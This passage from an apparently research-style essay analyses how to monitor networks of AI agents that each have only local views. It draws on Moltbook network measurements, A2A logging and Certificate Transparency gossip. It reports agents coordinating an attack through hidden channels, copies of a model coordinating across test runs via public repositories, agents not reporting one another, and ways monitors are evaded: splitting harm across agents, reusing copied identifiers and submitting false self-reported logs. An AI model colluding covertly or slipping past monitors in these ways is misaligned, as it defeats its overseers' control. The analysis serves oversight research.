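A company that runs all the agents can also record everything they do. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine with no internet access, connected only to a gateway that passed its requests to the language model, a shared database and a shared code repository. A classifier screened each agent's commands and file changes before they took effect, and a second monitor reviewed all the agents' actions offline.

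The gateway is connected directly to every agent, so whoever runs it sees what a central observer would see, and the locality limits don't apply. A program could find a closed loop or a second coordinator by searching the records. The remaining difficulty is the amount of text. An earlier version of the project produced about 6 billion tokens, and this one produced a third as many. To keep up, a monitor would have to read about 19,000 tokens per second.

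An operator with a complete record may still check each agent separately. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that, as far as Anderson knows, all current monitoring protocols follow each agent's actions separately, which means the monitors have radius 0. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. According to Anderson, the company's monitoring failed because the harm was spread across the agents. The short radius was a design choice here, and the operator could extend it by comparing records it already had.

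Central monitoring also suits how agents currently work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". Agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and response. They do worse as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. While this remains true, most teams will probably have a lead agent whose monitor sees every helper.

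### Agents with different owners

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different companies work together. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the agents as "independent, potentially opaque", and one of its goals is to let them cooperate without access to each other's internals. In the customs example, the carrier's company would see only the messages its own agent exchanges with direct contacts, much like a monitor in the LOCAL model before the first round.

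To see further, the carrier needs the translation firm's cooperation. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional add-on to the main protocol in which an agent returns a log of the requests it made while working on a task. The log would show the carrier whom the translation firm's agent contacted, extending the carrier's view by one link. If every agent attached the logs it had received to its own, the first company in the chain could reconstruct the whole route.

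But the agent being checked supplies this log itself, and the carrier has no independent record to compare it with. A false account in the log need not contradict a neighbour's record, whereas in a locally checkable proof it would have to. The log is closer to advice that the carrier has to accept as correct.

Companies can also agree to create a central observer. *A2A*, documentation from the software vendor Splunk, describes a tool that combines A2A interactions into a single trace, including calls to language models, use of tools and handovers between agents. Developers install it in their own projects, so the trace presumably leaves out any agent whose owner hasn't installed it.

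Tracing tools usually attach an identifier to a request and pass it along with each later request. Such an identifier could solve the running example of twelve agents. If each monitor checked that its agent passed the identifier on unchanged, agent 1's monitor would recognise the task when agent 12 returned it, however much the agents had reworded it. This conclusion is an inference, and it assumes that agent 1's monitor stores the identifiers its agent has sent out.

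### Measured networks of agents

Nobody appears to have published a map of private dealings between companies' agents. The best measurements come from Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) studies the forum's first three and a half days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) uses all the posts available on 2 February. Both count two agents as linked if one replied to the other.

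*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) followed the forum for 30 days and linked agents that had reacted to the same post at almost the same time. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) used a much smaller sample, about 380 agents judging by its density. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) studied a different network, the Pilot Protocol, using only metadata.

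| Network | Agents | Average distance | Diameter | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, first 3.5 days | 5,981 | 2.91 | 41 | The median agent replied to one other agent |
| Moltbook, 2 February | 17,417 | – | – | 10% of agents received nearly half of all replies |
| Moltbook, 30 days | 11,874 | – | – | 1% of agents held 46% of the betweenness |
| Moltbook, small sample | About 380 | 3.44 | 9 | – |
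| Pilot Protocol | 626 | – | – | The busiest agent had 39 links |

Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest routes between other agents. The largest study, *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), covered 174,458 active agents out of 1.6 million registered. It found that a few hubs dominated the forum in each of the eight weeks it observed.

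Distances were short in both samples where researchers measured them. An average of 2.91 links means that at least 52% of pairs, and probably many more, were no more than four links apart. A monitor with a radius of three or four could therefore have seen much of the forum. But a guarantee that covers every agent depends on the largest distance, and at least two agents were 41 links apart, so seeing the whole forum could have taken far longer.

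### What hubs do for a monitor

A hub's monitor can see a large part of the network after a single round. One post in the MoltGraph data drew comments from 895 different agents, so a monitor on the post's author would have had at least 7% of the agents within one link. An operator who could run only a few strong monitors would do well to put them on the 1% of agents with the highest betweenness, a group of only about 120.

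The hubs were also much more like central observers than like ordinary nodes. Holtz found, as did Hou and Ji, that busy agents dealt mostly with less active ones, not with each other. In such a network, most monitors depend on a hub's monitor for information about anything beyond their own contacts. If that monitor crashes partway through a round, the others may have no quick way to reconcile what they received, as the earlier example of a ring with a broker showed.

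The Pilot Protocol network was disconnected, with only 65.8% of its agents in the main connected part and 66 with no links at all. Most certificate schemes assume a connected network. If two agents in separate parts both acted as coordinator, every certificate in each part could name that part's own coordinator, and all the monitors would accept.

These measurements may be a poor guide to business networks. Researchers could map Moltbook because its posts are public, so a central observer could watch it too. Chains of delegation between companies may be longer and have fewer hubs. The networks where monitors would have only local views are also hard for anyone to measure. Replies are an imperfect measure of contact, since an agent can read a post and act on it without replying.

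### Links that nobody recorded

In recent incidents, agents have created links outside the expected graph. Anderson describes tests in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to work independently but coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face through unintended channels. OpenAI cleared the first channel without recognising what it was, and the agents later set it up again. The UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

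OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests. The incident therefore shows that a list of approved contacts can be wrong, but not that working monitors would have missed the channels. A certificate proving that no data can pass between two groups would have been useless here, because it covers only recorded links.

Anderson also knows of no evidence that any of OpenAI's agents tried to report or stop the others. The evidence suggests that agents were unlikely to find the channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that saw it may have been the least likely to report it. Designs that use the agents themselves as monitors could have the same problem.

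### A graph that keeps changing

The theorems also assume that the network does not change while monitors exchange messages, but on Moltbook it did. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for bursts in which at least five agents reacted to the same post within ten minutes. They found 5,479 bursts, which averaged almost nine agents and about four minutes each. These bursts are not necessarily malicious, since a popular post can also attract many agents at once.

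If monitors take six seconds per round, information would take about four minutes to cross a network with a diameter of 41, and an average burst would be over by the time the information reached the most distant monitor. Over the average distance of about three links, it would take about 18 seconds. To handle this delay, monitors could store timestamped records and check the network's state at an earlier moment, but they would then detect misconduct only after it had happened.

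Identifiers are unstable as well. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, point out that anyone can copy, modify or restart an agent with almost no effort. A developer could change an agent slightly and present it as a new one to escape a penalty.

Copying causes a different failure. Suppose an operator copies the coordinator and both copies keep the same identifier. The certificates meant to rule out a second coordinator then show the expected name to both copies' monitors, and no monitor raises an alarm. This is an inference, but it suggests that certificates for AI agents would need identifiers that belong to one running copy, not to a model or an account.

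### Monitors that fail or mislead

Real monitors aren't perfectly synchronized, and they sometimes stop. Before Anthropic gave each of its agents a separate virtual machine, it ran them on one shared machine. More than half of its runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Monitors on that machine could have failed together when the agents most needed watching. An operator could reduce this risk by running monitors on separate machines.

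It is harder to verify that monitors are honest. Lu and colleagues tested Moltbook accounts for four signs of puppet accounts, such as duplicate content and synchronised posting, and found at least one sign in 66.1% of agents. This criterion is loose, because many ordinary agents also post at regular intervals or repeat themselves. But if one owner can create accounts freely, counting reports gives little protection. An earlier result requires t + 1 matching verdicts when up to t monitors may lie, which helps only if something limits t. Operators could count companies instead of monitors if creating a company is harder than creating an account.

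Monitors may also adopt bad behaviour from the agents they watch. Anderson writes that it is unclear whether ideas that spread between agents can also spread to their monitors. Monitors usually run on a different model from the agents, which may help, but Anderson notes that this model is less often from a different family.

### Certificate Transparency

A network of partial observers has operated on the web for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a website, it relies on a website certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. (These are unrelated to the certificates that help monitors check a property.) In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper responded with Certificate Transparency, which they published as an internet specification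 in 2013.

Under this system, companies that issue website certificates submit them to public logs, where a site's owner can search for certificates they never requested. Each log regularly signs a short summary of all its entries. It can prove that an entry is included by supplying a list of hashes whose length grows logarithmically with the number of entries. For a billion entries, this takes about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that a new summary still covers every entry in an old one.

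A dishonest log operator could defeat these checks by keeping two versions of the log. The operator would show a browser the version with a false certificate and show the site's owner the version without it. Each version is internally consistent, so neither observer can find an error alone. This is another case where a bad state looks good to each observer separately, but the observers could expose it by comparing summaries of the versions they saw.

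The 2013 specification therefore called for observers to exchange summaries, known as gossip, and left the method for a later document. Linus Nordberg, Daniel Kahn Gillmor and Tom Ritter drafted one for the Internet Engineering Task Force. Browsers would pass what they had seen to websites, or report it to an auditor the user trusted. One problem was privacy, because evidence about a website's certificate can reveal that someone visited the site. The draft expired in 2018 without becoming a standard, and no major browser adopted it.

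More centralised measures took its place. Chrome accepts a website certificate only if it comes with signed promises to publish it from at least two logs run by different operators, so one dishonest operator can't hide it alone. Since 2021, Chrome has also checked a sample of these promises against Google's view of the logs. Sampling is likely to catch widespread attacks but miss targeted ones. If Google checked one connection in 10,000, it would almost certainly check a false certificate used 100,000 times, but would have only a 0.1% chance of checking one used ten times.

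Some newer systems, such as Sigsum, add witnesses, independent parties that remember a log's last summary and sign the next one only if the two are consistent. Readers accept a summary only if enough witnesses have signed it.

A log can fail even when its operator is honest. In 2021, a single flipped bit in a log called Yeti 2022 made its entries inconsistent with its signed summary. Observers noticed, but the operator couldn't repair the log and had to stop using it for new certificates. Like the altered hop count in an earlier section, the error led to a justified investigation even though nobody had done anything wrong.

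AI monitors could face the same kind of split view. Suppose a platform publishes a notice naming agent 3 as the only coordinator, but shows some companies a version naming agent 9. If the network of monitors is connected, at least two neighbours must have different versions, so monitors that already exchange messages with their neighbours can find the mismatch by comparing notices in one round. Browsers had no regular contact with each other, so AI monitors might find gossip easier to adopt. Companies would still have to agree to it, and the privacy problem could return if the messages revealed who their customers were.

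### Whether anyone has applied the theorems to AI

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to apply the LOCAL model's bounds on radius, or the bounds on certificate size, directly to the oversight of AI agents, though several related lines of work come close.

The nearest work is *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026), which proposes distributed proof checking for AI systems while they run. The components form a hierarchy. Each has a condition that its state must always satisfy and a rule for permitted changes, and it votes on every proposed change that affects it. A parent allows a joint step only if all its children agree and the step satisfies the parent's own conditions. The main theorem shows that if every component and every parent meets its local obligations, the whole hierarchy meets the specification at the top. The proof assistant Lean has checked the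 result.

A spending limit illustrates the idea, although the example isn't Gopinath's. Suppose a lead agent with $100 gives limits of $60 and $40 to two helpers, which divide their limits among helpers of their own. Each parent only has to check that its direct children's limits add up to no more than its own. If every parent does this and the agents at the bottom keep to their limits, total spending can't exceed $100.

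This guarantees that local checks are enough in a suitable hierarchy, whereas the LOCAL bounds show where they are not enough in an arbitrary network. Gopinath also requires a system to stay able to do certain useful things, because a system that refused every task would satisfy a rule that only forbids behaviour. Using the design would require proof that the running software and its effects on the outside world match the mathematical model. The communicating network of Lean checkers is still a proposal.

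*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses the theory of error-correcting codes instead. In its example, four agents each check one step of a mathematical proof, and three others check whether groups of steps fit together. A group check passes only if every step in the group is correct, so the agents can use a passing check to fill in a missing verdict on one of those steps. The agents exchange messages over a fixed network, much as in the LOCAL model, but the paper studies how to recover reliable verdicts from noisy ones, not how far a monitor must see.

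Other researchers, including Grötschla and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, have used the setting to test how well agents work together rather than to oversee them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which hopes to fund oversight from partial observations, suggests building on AI control, scalable oversight and mechanism design, but the theory of local checking isn't on its list.
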